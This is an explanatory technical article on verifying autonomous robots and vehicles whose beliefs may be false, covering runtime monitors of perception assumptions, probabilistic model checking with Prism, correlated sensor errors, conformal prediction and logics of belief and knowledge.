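The monitor reported the mast failure only when the agent issued its next command, because the percept `mast(open)` could still have arrived before then. If the agent had waited for the mast to open before issuing another command, the monitor would never have reported the failure.

A monitor cannot detect the failure of an assumption that something "eventually" happens. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, a finite record cannot refute ◇p ("eventually p"), because p may still become true later. The satellite's assumption that a requested route eventually arrives is one example. For a monitor to report a violation, engineers would have to replace "eventually" with a deadline.

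A more serious limit is that the monitor receives the same kind of input as the agent, percepts, and has no separate access to the world. Suppose the weakened car's distance sensor wrongly reports `safe`, and the driver accelerates. The trace expression allows this sequence, so the car can crash without an alarm. If the sensor wrongly withdraws `safe` while the driver is accelerating, the monitor reports a violation even if the road is empty.

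The obstacle robot depends on the assumption □(obstacle → ◇B obstacle), which means that whenever an obstacle is actually present, the robot will eventually believe that it is. When the camera misses an obstacle, the monitor receives the same events as it would in a clear corridor. Engineers could add a second sensor, such as a bumper switch, and have the monitor report disagreements between the two, but the monitor would still miss any error that both sensors made.

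### Agents that notice failed actions

An agent can also track whether its own actions work. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020), Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues propose that an action start as "functional", become "suspect" when it fails, and become "deprecated" after repeated failures.

Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, in *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, implement this in Gwendolen for a robot that patrols numbered waypoints. Each action has a description of when it applies and how it should change the agent's beliefs:

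```
{at(0)} move(0, 1) {-at(0), +at(1)}
```

After each move, the agent compares its beliefs with this description and logs a success or failure. Suppose an obstacle blocks the way to waypoint 1, and the robot's avoidance software keeps taking it to waypoint 3. After four failures, the threshold in this example, the agent rewrites the description so that `move(0, 1)` leads to waypoint 3. When failures have different outcomes, the agent gives recent ones more weight. A planner then repairs the patrol by sending the robot to waypoint 3 first, then from there to waypoint 1.

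*Adaptable Beliefs-Desires-Intentions Reasoning* (Stringer, 2025) adds time limits so that the agent can respond when an expected percept never arrives. In one example, a robot abandons its move to a fire exit if it has not reached the exit after 300 seconds.

Stringer tested the method in simulations where every available action failed. The abstract reports an average increase of 55 per cent in agents completing their missions, but the conclusions report that an average of 55 per cent of agents completed them. The two claims agree only if the increase was 55 percentage points from zero.

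The thesis acknowledges that agents of this kind assume their perceptions are accurate. If a faulty position sensor reported waypoint 3 whenever the robot was at waypoint 1, the agent would log four successful moves as failures and replace a correct description with a false one. The opposite error is also possible, because the rescue robot records its new position before it moves. If its wheels were jammed, a comparison with its beliefs would still count the move as a success.

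### Monitoring a neural network's estimates

A monitor can detect some false estimates if it includes a model of how the system moves. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes such a monitor for TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading from camera images. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction.

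Proving how the network responds to every possible image is infeasible. The team therefore left the network out and calculated which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe. The result is called the weakest assumption, because it restricts the network no more than safety requires. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the aircraft's position into left, centre and right, and its heading into left, straight and right.
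2. Model the controller and the aircraft's motion, and let the network output any estimate at any time.
3. Mark every state in which the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far, and work back to the estimate that led the controller to cause it.
4. Forbid those estimates and allow everything else.

The aircraft has no access to its true position while taxiing, so the team calculated a version of the assumption that refers only to estimates and used it for the monitor. With the divisions above, this version has 7 states, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 99.

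The monitor allows harmless errors. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight, but the network estimates that it is left of the centreline and heading right. The controller steers straight in either case, so the monitor accepts the estimate.

The controller's commands depend only on the network's estimates, and the model gives the effect of each command. From a known starting point, the monitor can therefore use the sequence of estimates to work out where the aircraft should be, even when those estimates are wrong. If it should be on the left side of the taxiway but the network places it on the right, the controller may be about to steer it off the left edge, so the monitor raises an alarm. This keeps the aircraft safe however wrong the network is, as long as the starting position and the models of the controller and motion are right.

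The motion model does not include wind. Suppose a gust pushes the aircraft to the right while the network's estimates still place it on the centreline. The controller steers straight ahead, the monitor accepts every estimate, and the aircraft may drift off the taxiway.

Now suppose the network correctly reports that the aircraft is on the right, and the controller steers it back to the centre. In the model, which has no gust, this correction moves the aircraft from the centre to the left. If a second gust pushes the aircraft to the right and the network again reports this correctly, the monitor raises an alarm, because another correction would take the modelled aircraft off the left edge.

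Păsăreanu and colleagues also used the network's measured errors to calculate how often the monitor would raise an alarm. For both versions of the network they tested, the probability of at least one alarm approached 1 as the run got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version.

### Combining uncertain monitors

Many assumptions about perception are hard to check with a yes-or-no rule. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2022), Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues have each monitor estimate the probability that its assumption holds. They first write a logical formula for the combinations of assumptions that are enough for the safety proof. They then calibrate each monitor, so that an assumption holds about 90 per cent of the time when its monitor outputs 0.9, and combine the probabilities with a function that suits the formula.

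The probability that all of a proof's assumptions hold depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a proof needs ten assumptions, and the monitor for each reports a 0.95 probability that it holds. If failures are independent, the probability that all ten hold is about 0.60. If we don't know how the failures are related, it could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. Fog, for example, could make several assumptions about a camera fail together.

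Ruchkin and colleagues prove bounds on the error in the combined figure, which is the probability that the proof applies. In two case studies, their monitors predicted safety violations. The probability that the proof applies can be lower than the probability that the system is safe, because an assumption can fail without causing harm. Calibration can also become inaccurate if operating conditions differ from those in the calibration data.

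### After an alarm

Dennis lists three possible responses to an alarm: log it for later analysis, hand control to a human, or enter a fail-safe mode. Logging is enough during testing. Handing over control requires someone who is available and has time to act, but the satellite in the earlier example is out of contact with any one ground station for most of its 90-minute orbit.

The original proof doesn't establish how the agent should respond to a violation, because no run in the structured environment contains one, so AJPF has never checked what the agent does afterward. Engineers could make the alarm a percept and use an unstructured environment to prove that if the agent believes there is an alarm, it eventually issues "stop", but they would still need evidence that stopping is safe.

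Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, tested this kind of fallback with a simulated delivery robot. The robot's proof assumed that obstacles move no faster than 0.2 metres per second. If the monitor detected a faster obstacle within a set radius, the robot braked. Braking prevented some collisions, but others still occurred when the obstacle was too fast. When the radius was too small, the robot collided even with obstacles that kept to the assumed limit.

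Suppose a robot needs two seconds to stop. An obstacle moving at 0.2 metres per second travels 0.4 metres in that time, but one moving at 1 metre per second travels two metres. If the robot reacts only to obstacles within one metre, the faster one will reach the robot before it stops. So the fallback replaces the original assumed limit on obstacle speed with a higher one, which also needs evidence.

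Aniculaesei and colleagues used a requirement called passive safety, which rules out collisions only while the robot is moving. A robot that stops in the path of a vehicle satisfies this requirement even if the vehicle then hits the robot.

The taxiing monitor leaves very little time for a fallback. Because it allows every estimate that is not immediately dangerous, its alarm comes just before the command that would break the safety limits. By then the aircraft may already be on the right of the taxiway and heading further right. If the fallback is to brake, the aircraft will keep rolling towards the edge for some distance. The proof does not show that it will stop in time, because the model's only commands are to go straight, turn left and turn right.

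AJPF verified the agent's original plans, so that verification doesn't cover repaired ones. Stringer suggests checking repaired plans during quiet periods, but warns that AJPF may be too slow if the agent needs them quickly. Engineers could instead verify in advance the repairs for failures they expect.

Stringer also warns against learning by trial and error when failure is dangerous. If a drone's failing rotors make it lose an extra 10 metres of height during a manoeuvre, experimenting with that manoeuvre could make it crash. The thesis recommends a controlled stop in such cases, which for a drone in the air means landing with the same failing rotors.

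## How likely are the beliefs to be true, and what does that do to the guarantee?

The rescue robot's proof assumes that the robot's sensors are always right, and the satellite's proof assumes that every manoeuvre succeeds. No real camera or thruster is that reliable. Engineers can instead measure how often such an assumption fails and use that to calculate the probability that the whole system does what it should.

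Dennis and colleagues would like to have a theorem of the kind that if the sensors are right 98 per cent of the time and 98 per cent of actions succeed, then 97 per cent of the time the agent never comes to believe that it is in a bad state. The figures are only an illustration, and a real theorem would need a definition of what "of the time" counts. If a mission needs one sensor reading and one action, and they fail independently, both go right with probability 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96 per cent. If it needs ten of each, the probability that all of them go right is about 67 per cent.

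The conclusion is still about a belief, so a robot with no sensors would meet this standard 100 per cent of the time. In their work on explainable autonomy, Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating verified properties into ordinary language for people without formal training. Their example is that the agent will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". Readers will also need to know how often that belief is true.

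### Adding probabilities to an agent program

AJPF tries each random percept both ways but does not record which is more likely. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2018) added this information by writing a Java class in which each option has a probability. In normal use the class picks an option at random, but under AJPF it makes the checker follow every option and label each branch with its probability.

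This produces a Markov chain, a set of states in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. AJPF writes the chain to a file for Prism, a probabilistic model checker. The file numbers each state and lists which of the property's basic statements are true there, but omits the rest of the agent's memory.

Their first example is a simulated unmanned aircraft whose radar is 90 per cent reliable. The agent has three plans, one of which is to evade if it is airborne and believes a collision is coming. They checked two properties:

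| Property | Checker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| □(B collision → ◇A evade) | AJPF | holds on every run |
| □(P(collision) → ◇A evade) | Prism | holds with probability 0.9 |

(The article prints the first formula without the □, which would restrict it to the start of the flight.)

In the second property, P(collision) means that the simulated aircraft really is on a collision course, whether or not the agent has noticed, so the result is about the modelled world. Since the agent always evades when it believes a collision is coming, the 10 per cent shortfall is due entirely to the radar.

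Prism returned 0.9, the figure the engineers had put in, so the example mainly tests the translation. A larger version, with an air traffic control agent and 22 plans in total, also gave 0.9. The calculation is more useful when several unreliable parts interact and the answer isn't obvious from the inputs. Dennis and colleagues have in mind a robot that hands a table leg to a person, judging from the person's gaze and hand position whether they are ready to take it. Engineers would like to know how likely the robot is to drop the leg.

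The aircraft models were small, with between 16 and 408 states. AJPF took between 1 and 19 seconds to generate each one, and Prism took a little over a second to check it. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) reports a separate method that translates single-agent GOAL programs for Prism or for Storm, another probabilistic model checker.

### Calculating risk while driving

An agent can also use probabilities to choose what to do. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proposed running Prism during operation to improve an agent's choices. *Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to a vehicle looking for a space in a car park. The vehicle's decisions come from a BDI agent that isn't written in Gwendolen.

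Before the vehicle drives, MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, checks that the agent's rules never make a statement both true and false, and that each round of reasoning eventually settles. The check took 0.038 seconds for 1,052,670 states. Like AJPF, MCMAS does not check whether the statements are true of the car park.

While the vehicle is moving, the agent builds a probabilistic model of each moving object nearby and updates it every 100 milliseconds. In one example, the model gives a pedestrian walking towards the vehicle a 60 per cent chance of staying in their lane, a 30 per cent chance of moving behind another car, and a 10 per cent chance of stopping. For the vehicle's planned path, Prism calculated a collision probability of at most 0.252 with the pedestrian and 0.003 with the other car. Each calculation took less than 40 milliseconds, which leaves the agent time to compare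 other paths.

These probabilities describe what people might do after the vehicle has detected them. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the agent builds no model of that person, and the calculated risk does not increase. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues also accept that their figures may not match how pedestrians and drivers behave.

### From a classifier's errors to a car's behaviour

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, put perception errors into the calculation. They start from a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often a classifier reports each class when each class is really present. In their example, the classifier looks at a pavement beside the road:

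| Reported as | Really a pedestrian | Really another object | Really empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The road has 65 cells, and the pavement is next to cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise. Its speed, measured in cells per step, can change by at most one at each step. The car speeds up when the classifier reports "empty" and slows to a very low speed when it reports "object". When it reports "pedestrian", the car follows a controller that the team generated automatically from the requirements, so that it stops in cell 56. Like a Gwendolen agent, the car accepts whatever label it receives.

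The method has four steps:

1. Fix what is really on the pavement, for example a pedestrian.
2. For each position and speed of the car, and each label the classifier might report, work out the car's next position and speed.
3. Give that move the probability of the label, taken from the "really a pedestrian" column. If several labels lead to the same move, add their probabilities.
4. Give the resulting Markov chain and the required property to a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely the property is to hold.

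If every label were correct, the car would always stop for a pedestrian, but with this matrix it often does not. Suppose it starts at 10 cells per step, which leaves just enough road to stop if it slows down at every step. Either "pedestrian" or "object" will slow it down during the first nine steps, but only "pedestrian" will make it stop at the last. The probability that it stops in time is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9 per cent.

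Slower cars generally do better, because they observe the pavement more often and have more chances to recover from an error. If the top speed is one cell per step, only the label just before cell 56 matters. The car then correctly drives past an object with probability 13/15, and by the same reasoning it stops for a pedestrian with probability 10/15.

Designers can also set the classifier to report a pedestrian on weaker evidence. This raises its recall, the share of real pedestrians that it reports, but usually lowers its precision, the share of its pedestrian reports that are right. The car then stops for more pedestrians, but also stops more often when the pavement is empty. Designers of safety-critical systems typically favour recall, but Badithela and colleagues found that maximising either measure alone could not satisfy all the requirements.

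The example uses an invented confusion matrix and assumes that what is on the pavement never changes and that the classifier is equally accurate at every distance. The method also multiplies the probabilities from successive steps, which treats the errors as independent.

### Errors that come together

Suppose a camera misses a pedestrian in 2 per cent of frames, and the car is in danger only if the camera misses three frames in a row. The probability of that depends heavily on how the errors are related:

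| How the misses are related | Calculation | Three misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 | 8 in a million |
| after each miss, a 50 per cent chance of missing the next frame | 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 5,000 in a million |
| one cause produces all three | 0.02 | 20,000 in a million |

The last figure is 2,500 times the first, yet the confusion matrix would be the same in all three cases, because the camera misses 2 per cent of frames in each. A dirty lens or low sun can easily affect several frames in a row. Engineers could extend the Markov chain to record whether the camera missed the previous frame, but they would need data on sequences of frames to estimate the probabilities.

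Treating errors as independent can also make a system look worse than it is. The fast car in the previous example needs ten suitable labels in a row. If the classifier chose one label at the start and kept it, the car would stop for the pedestrian with probability 10/15, or 67 per cent, rather than 9 per cent. Clustered errors can help a system that a single error can defeat, although they harm one that fails only after several errors.

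### Averages, particular conditions and new places

A single error rate also hides differences between conditions. Bensalem and colleagues define a classifier's error rate as an average over all possible inputs, weighted by how likely each input is in use. The rate can therefore change when people use the system differently, even if the classifier stays the same.

Suppose a car drives by day 90 per cent of the time, when its camera misses 1 per cent of frames, and at night 10 per cent of the time, when it misses 11 per cent. The average miss rate is 2 per cent, but for someone who drives only at night it is 11 per cent. Even if misses are independent within each condition, the overall chance of three in a row is about 134 in a million, not the 8 in a million calculated from the average, and nearly all of that chance comes from night driving.

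Detection also becomes less reliable as objects get further away. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) points out that standard measures score individual frames without accounting for this, and proposes measuring the greatest distance at which a system still detects objects consistently. For a car that needs 90 metres to brake, this is more useful than an average over all distances.

Engineers could also use a separate confusion matrix for each band of distance, but Cleaveland and colleagues warn that a model checker might then pass an unsafe system. Each entry is an estimate from limited data, and the true rate varies within the band. Their own method allows for both problems by using ranges of detection probabilities. The checker uses the least favourable values in these ranges, so it computes a lower bound on the probability of safety. In their tests on emergency braking, this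 bound was cautious, while the estimates from simpler methods were not.

A range also allows for some correlation between errors. The bound holds as long as the chance of a miss, given everything that has happened so far, stays within the range. The bound may fail if one miss makes the next almost certain.

A model built from data in one place may also be wrong in another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* handles this with two probabilities. Engineers use data from the original environment to build a model with ranges, and a model checker calculates the minimum probability that the system is safe according to that model. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the system's behaviour there still falls within the ranges.

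The result might be a 95 per cent probability that the model fits the new environment and, if it does, at least a 99 per cent probability that the system is safe. There is no guarantee in the other 5 per cent of cases, so the overall probability of safety is at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 per cent. Wider ranges make the model more likely to fit but lower the guaranteed probability of safety when it does. The method reliably distinguished familiar from changed conditions in simulations of a waypoint-following task and a car that uses camera images to climb a hill. But it needs data from the new environment, so it cannot help with conditions that nobody has recorded.

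### Why rare failures are expensive to rule out

A fairly small test can establish a modest error rate. If a camera detects the pedestrian in about 150 independent test frames without a miss, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate is below 2 per cent, because a camera with a 2 per cent miss rate would pass this test only about 5 per cent of the time.

By the same reasoning, showing that a failure is rare takes many tests. To be 95 per cent confident that three misses in a row happen in fewer than 8 in a million encounters, engineers need about 375,000 independent encounters with no such run of misses, or about 593,000 if it happens once. Thirty frames of the same person crossing the road do not count as thirty independent tests, and if the developers retrain the detector, the earlier results no longer apply directly.

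Testing 150 frames can show that the miss rate is below 2 per cent. Cubing that rate to get 8 in a million assumes that errors are independent, which the 150 frames do not support. Showing a rate that low without the assumption would take hundreds of thousands of tests.

Simulation can supply many more encounters, but the resulting figure applies to the simulator. Engineers would still have to show that the camera makes the same errors, in the same sequences, on real roads.

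### Checking sequences of detections

Engineers can also write requirements for sequences of detections directly. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues developed Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic for this purpose. It adds positions, regions and exact times to temporal logic, so that a formula can follow an object from frame to frame. One requirement is that the system assign each newly detected object a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears.

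In six frames from KITTI, a public driving dataset, a detector breaks this requirement by labelling a cyclist as a pedestrian two frames after first detecting them. Engineers who find the rule too strict can instead require the right class in, say, four frames out of five.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues give an example of the same kind of inconsistency from a fatal crash. In 2018, an Uber vehicle hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Several of its sensors had detected the person before the crash, but the perception system did not settle on one class, so the vehicle could not predict where the person was going. A measure that scores each frame separately would not capture this failure.

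Some of the checks work without labels for the correct answers. For example, objects should not jump across the scene between frames, and every three-dimensional box the system draws around an object should contain at least one point from the laser scanner. The team's software checks recordings after a drive, whereas a runtime monitor works during the drive. The software also found inconsistent labels in public datasets, which matters because engineers use such labels to measure error rates.

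A detector can pass these consistency checks and still be wrong. If it calls a cyclist a pedestrian in every frame, it passes the check for a constant class. If it never detects the cyclist, the requirement about newly detected objects does not apply. The formula □¬B collision has the same weakness, since it is true of a robot without sensors. To find such errors, engineers need recordings with correct labels. They can then use the logic to count how often the detector misses a pedestrian three times in a row, without multiplying single-frame rates.

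### Setting a limit on the error

A system may not need its perception to be exactly right. A perception contract is a limit on perception error that is strict enough for engineers to prove the rest of the system safe. The 10-metre allowance for sensor error in the cruise control example is one such contract. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* notes that researchers had not studied these contracts under visual conditions that differ from those in the original data.

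Engineers still need evidence that the sensor stays within the limit. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, calculates a bound from measured errors without assuming a particular distribution for them. Suppose engineers compare 99 sensor readings with the true gap and sort the errors by size. There is at least a 95 per cent probability that the next error will be no larger than the 95th smallest. If the 95th smallest error is 10 metres or less, a single new reading has at least a 95 per cent probability of meeting the contract.

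This works because the new error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, if the new reading comes from the same conditions as the 99 earlier ones. If the engineers took all 99 on dry roads, the limit may be wrong in heavy rain. Even when the conditions match, the 95 per cent is an average over all conditions, so errors could exceed the limit more often at night and less often by day.

Conformal prediction also needs many readings to rule out rare failures. With 99 readings, the strongest limit it can give is the largest error measured, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. Engineers would need 124,999 readings to get a limit that fails no more than 8 times in a million.

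A car also takes many readings on each journey. Suppose its guarantee depends on 20 of them all staying within an error limit, and each has at least a 95 per cent chance of doing so. If the errors are independent, at least one reading will exceed the limit on up to 64 per cent of journeys. If the errors are related in the least favourable way, that could happen on every journey.

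## Can a logic compare what the agent believes with what is true?

An error rate measures how often an agent's beliefs are false, but not what the agent will do when a particular belief is false. To reason about that, we need formulas that mention both the belief and the fact, such as B clear ∧ obstacle (the agent believes the way is clear, and there is an obstacle). At most, AJPF can compare a belief with a percept in its Java test environment. Several logics combine an agent's beliefs and a model of its surroundings in one system.

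### Knowledge, belief and stored statements

Logicians write K p for "the agent knows that p". Knowledge satisfies the axiom K p → p, which means that whatever an agent knows is true. Belief has no such axiom, so an agent can believe p when p is false.

*A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes* (de Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) uses the two common definitions of belief. An agent explicitly believes a statement if the statement is in its store. It implicitly believes a statement if the statement is true in every state the agent considers possible, meaning every state in which everything in its store is true. A robot that has stored "there is an obstacle" and "if there is an obstacle, the corridor is blocked" implicitly believes that the corridor is blocked, even if it has never stored that statement. AJPF's B is between the two, because it covers what is stored and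 also what the program's own rules can derive.

The two definitions give very different results when the store contains a contradiction. Webster and colleagues' aircraft agent could have two different fuel readings at once. If its store also contained the rule that an aircraft has only one fuel level, no state would make everything in the store true. The agent would then implicitly believe every statement, because no state consistent with the store would make the statement false. Its explicit beliefs would still be just the two readings and the rule, which describes the bug better.

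Implicit belief can also require an enormous number of states. De Lima and colleagues calculate that a game in which four players each hold five cards from a set of 50 needs about 5.5 × 10²³ states. Their model checker avoids listing them by working from the stored statements. It always reaches an answer, and its memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But it checks descriptions of what agents have stored, not a running agent program.

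### Knowledge without stored statements

*Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) proposed defining a machine's knowledge by how its state relates to its environment, instead of by the sentences it stores. *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) developed this idea. On this approach, a machine knows p if p is true in every situation where the machine could have its present state. Suppose a distance sensor is always accurate to within one metre. When it reads 3 metres, the machine knows that the obstacle is between 2 and 4 metres away, even if the reading is only a voltage on a wire.

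We can use this definition to restate an assumption about the obstacle robot's sensors. Suppose the robot believes there is an obstacle only when there is one. Then there is an obstacle whenever its store contains that belief, so the robot *knows* there is one. Conversely, if the robot knows there is an obstacle whenever it believes there is one, then the belief is always true, because knowledge is always true. The assumption □(B obstacle → obstacle) is therefore equivalent to □(B obstacle → K obstacle). If a false alarm could put the robot in exactly the same internal state as a real obstacle, the robot would not know there was an obstacle even when there was.

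This work, known as situated automata, also led to a way of building agents. According to the survey page *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a designer describes the agent in a logic of knowledge and compiles the description into a digital machine. The machine does not manipulate symbols, and it responds within a provable time limit. AJPF cannot establish such a limit for a Gwendolen agent. In a two-year programme for the US Air Force, Teleos Research extended the theory to probabilistic information and built a tool for writing programs that track changing conditions.

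To prove what such a machine knows, the designer must model every situation in which the machine could be in a given state. If the machine and the modelled environment are both finite, a computer can check the claim by going through their combined states. But the compiled machine has no store of beliefs, so this approach is an alternative to a BDI agent, not a way to verify one.

Wooldridge and Lomuscio (1999) separated several points at which information can get lost. Their VSK logic distinguishes what is true of the environment, what is visible, what the agent perceives and what it knows. We can apply these distinctions to a survivor under rubble:

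| Status | In the rescue example | If the next step fails |
|---|---|---|
| True | there is a survivor under the rubble | the rubble blocks all signs of the person |
| Visible | body heat reaches the surface | the robot's heat sensor is broken |
| Perceived | the heat sensor detects the person | the program discards the reading |
| Known | the robot's internal state carries the information | |

Wooldridge and Lomuscio model the agent and its environment as something like a finite-state machine, and relate formulas to the agent's design. For example, a formula stating that the agent perceives everything visible describes an agent whose sensors lose no available information. They give completeness results in *A Logic of Visibility, Perception, and Knowledge* (2000), showing that a set of axioms is enough to prove every formula true in all models of a given kind. These results are about classes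 of agents, so they do not verify a particular program.

VSK logic can describe a robot that misses a survivor. It would also need an operator for belief to describe one that mistakes a coat for a survivor, because knowledge cannot be false.

### Real altitude and perceived altitude

*Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Martins, Platzer and Leite, 2019) adds beliefs to the logic behind KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for physical motion. ("Doxastic" means "relating to belief".) Three air accidents, in which sensor failures gave the pilots false beliefs and a total of 574 people died, partly motivated the work.

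Their logic has separate variables for an aircraft's real altitude, alt, and the altitude the pilot perceives, alt_a. The pilot may consider many values of alt_a possible, and believes a statement if it is true for all of them. The formula B(alt_a > 1,000) ∧ alt ≤ 1,000 therefore describes a pilot who falsely believes the aircraft is above 1,000 feet.

Flying changes the real altitude but not the pilot's beliefs, which can be out of date until the pilot looks at the altimeter again. A "learning" step changes only the beliefs. A pilot can learn that one of two things has happened without learning which one. For example, a pilot who knows only that somebody has moved a switch to either "on" or "off" must consider both positions possible.

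In their example, the aircraft climbs or descends at 1,000 feet per second, a speed they chose to keep the arithmetic simple. The pilot makes a new decision at least every T seconds, and the altimeter's error is at most ε. If we measure altitude in thousands of feet, the aircraft can descend by at most T between decisions. The pilot descends only when B(alt_a − ε > T), and otherwise climbs. The proof that descending is safe has four steps:

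1. From the altimeter's error limit, the pilot believes that alt > alt_a − ε.
2. Before descending, the pilot believes that alt_a − ε > T.
3. The pilot therefore believes that alt > T. This statement no longer contains a perceived altitude, and in this logic such a belief is equivalent to the fact itself, so alt > T is true.
4. The aircraft descends by at most T before the next decision, so it stays above the ground.

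Platzer and Martins stress in *Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* that properties connecting belief with truth become critical to such an argument. Here, that connection is the error limit assumed in step 1. If a broken altimeter reads 3,000 feet too high, the proof does not apply.

The error limit in the published proof is also a problem, because it restricts how far the perceived altitude can be above the real one but not how far it can be below. After each observation, the pilot therefore considers arbitrarily low altitudes possible, never believes there is room to descend, and always climbs. The theorem is valid, but the modelled aircraft never makes the dangerous manoeuvre. Martins and colleagues use a two-sided limit elsewhere in the paper. With that limit, the four steps still work and the pilot can descend. For example, if T is one second and ε is 100 feet, the pilot descends when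 the real altitude is above 1,200 feet.

Martins and colleagues acknowledge that they could translate this example into the original logic, without a belief operator, by treating the perceived altitude as an ordinary variable. They argue that the translation gets complicated when a controller distinguishes what the pilot believes from what the pilot considers possible, and that it fails for some claims that a good outcome *can* happen. This is a reasonable case for their logic, but a simple safety proof with a fixed error limit gains little from it.

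Martins and colleagues prove that their rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. No algorithm can settle every question in the logic, because safety is already undecidable for this kind of physical model even when the model leaves out beliefs. They applied the logic only to the altitude example, not to a running controller.

### Which beliefs would justify the right action?

In *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, Rakow (2022) starts from the decisions a system needs to make and asks whether there is a way of forming beliefs that would justify them. In the main example, a car wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. If the oncoming car is fast, it will be out of the way in time, but if it is slow, turning would cause a collision. The turning car cannot measure the other car's position or type, but it can see its colour, which is red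 for fast cars and blue for slow ones.

Suppose the colour sensor swaps red and blue until the cars are close together. The car starts with a false belief but corrects it before it has to decide whether to turn, so it can still make the right choice for the right reason.

Now suppose the sensor always swaps the colours and the car always trusts it. There are two programs to compare:

| Program | Choice fits the beliefs | Result |
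|---|---|---|
| turns when it believes the other car is fast | yes | hits slow cars |
| turns when it believes the other car is slow | no | always avoids a collision |

A belief-relative proof would accept the program that crashes, because its choices fit its beliefs. Rakow's definition of an "autonomous-decisive" system excludes both programs. The system must choose an action that is best according to its current beliefs, and must also do as well in the modelled world as any strategy that uses the same observations.

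Rakow proves that a computer can always determine whether such a system is possible, and can construct one if it is. The engineer has to supply a finite model of the world, the possible observations, a finite set of possible beliefs, and a list of goals in order of priority. The algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. For each possible belief, find the actions that would be best if the belief were true.
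2. In the model of the world, allow only actions that at least one permitted belief would justify.
3. Search for a strategy that achieves the goals using only the available observations.
4. For each sequence of observations, assign the system a belief that justifies the action the strategy chooses.

The last step does not require the assigned belief to be true. With the swapped colours, the algorithm could assign "the other car is slow" whenever the sensor reports red, which happens to be correct. In another problem, it could assign a false belief because that belief justifies a useful action. Engineers can prevent some false beliefs by adding rules to the system's "knowledge base", such as a rule that beliefs must agree with the last two observations. Despite the name, these rules are also beliefs and can be false.

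Some systems fail the test because they are too uncertain. Suppose the car considers two starting positions possible, and turning is best from one but driving on is best from the other. No single action is best in both cases, so the car can't decide from its beliefs. An engineer who knows the real starting position could still give the car a fixed rule that works.

*Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) uses the same framework to work out what information a system needs. A combination of observations, built-in knowledge and possible beliefs is relevant if removing any part of it would make the system less successful. A car approaching a pedestrian crossing does not need to know the colour of people's shirts, but it may need to know how many people are crossing if saving time is also a goal, because a large group might make a detour worthwhile. This could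 help engineers choose what an agent should perceive, but only from the facts in their model.

Rakow intends the method for early design, when engineers are still deciding what a system should sense and believe. The examples are small models rather than running agents. Unlike BDI agents, the systems reconsider their choice at every step and do not commit to an earlier plan.

### A robot that trusts its sensor too much

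In a belief program, every test refers to the agent's beliefs, which can have probabilities. For example, the program might make the agent sense again while it is less than 50 per cent confident about its position. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) gives a method for verifying such programs when both sensing and movement are unreliable. The model also includes the agent's beliefs about its own sensors, which can be false.

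Their example is a robot looking for coffee at position 2 on a line. Its sensor is noisy, but the robot believes it is perfect:

| Robot's real position | Real chance that the sensor reports coffee | Chance according to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 1 or 3 | 10% | 0% |
| anywhere else | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the robot is at 0 but believes it is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. It tries to move one position to the right, which works half the time. It now assigns 25 per cent probability to position 0, 50 per cent to position 1 and 25 per cent to position 2. If its sensor then reports coffee, the robot rules out every position except 2 and becomes certain that it has arrived.

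Liu and Lakemeyer calculate that this happens within two steps with probability 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent. But a robot that starts at 0 can't reach the coffee at position 2 in one move. In every run that contributes to the 5 per cent, the robot is at position 1 when it becomes certain that it has arrived.

The properties in this framework can mention only the robot's beliefs. An engineer can ask how likely the robot is to become certain that it has found the coffee, but not how likely it is to be certain and wrong. The model contains the robot's real position, but the language for properties cannot refer to it.

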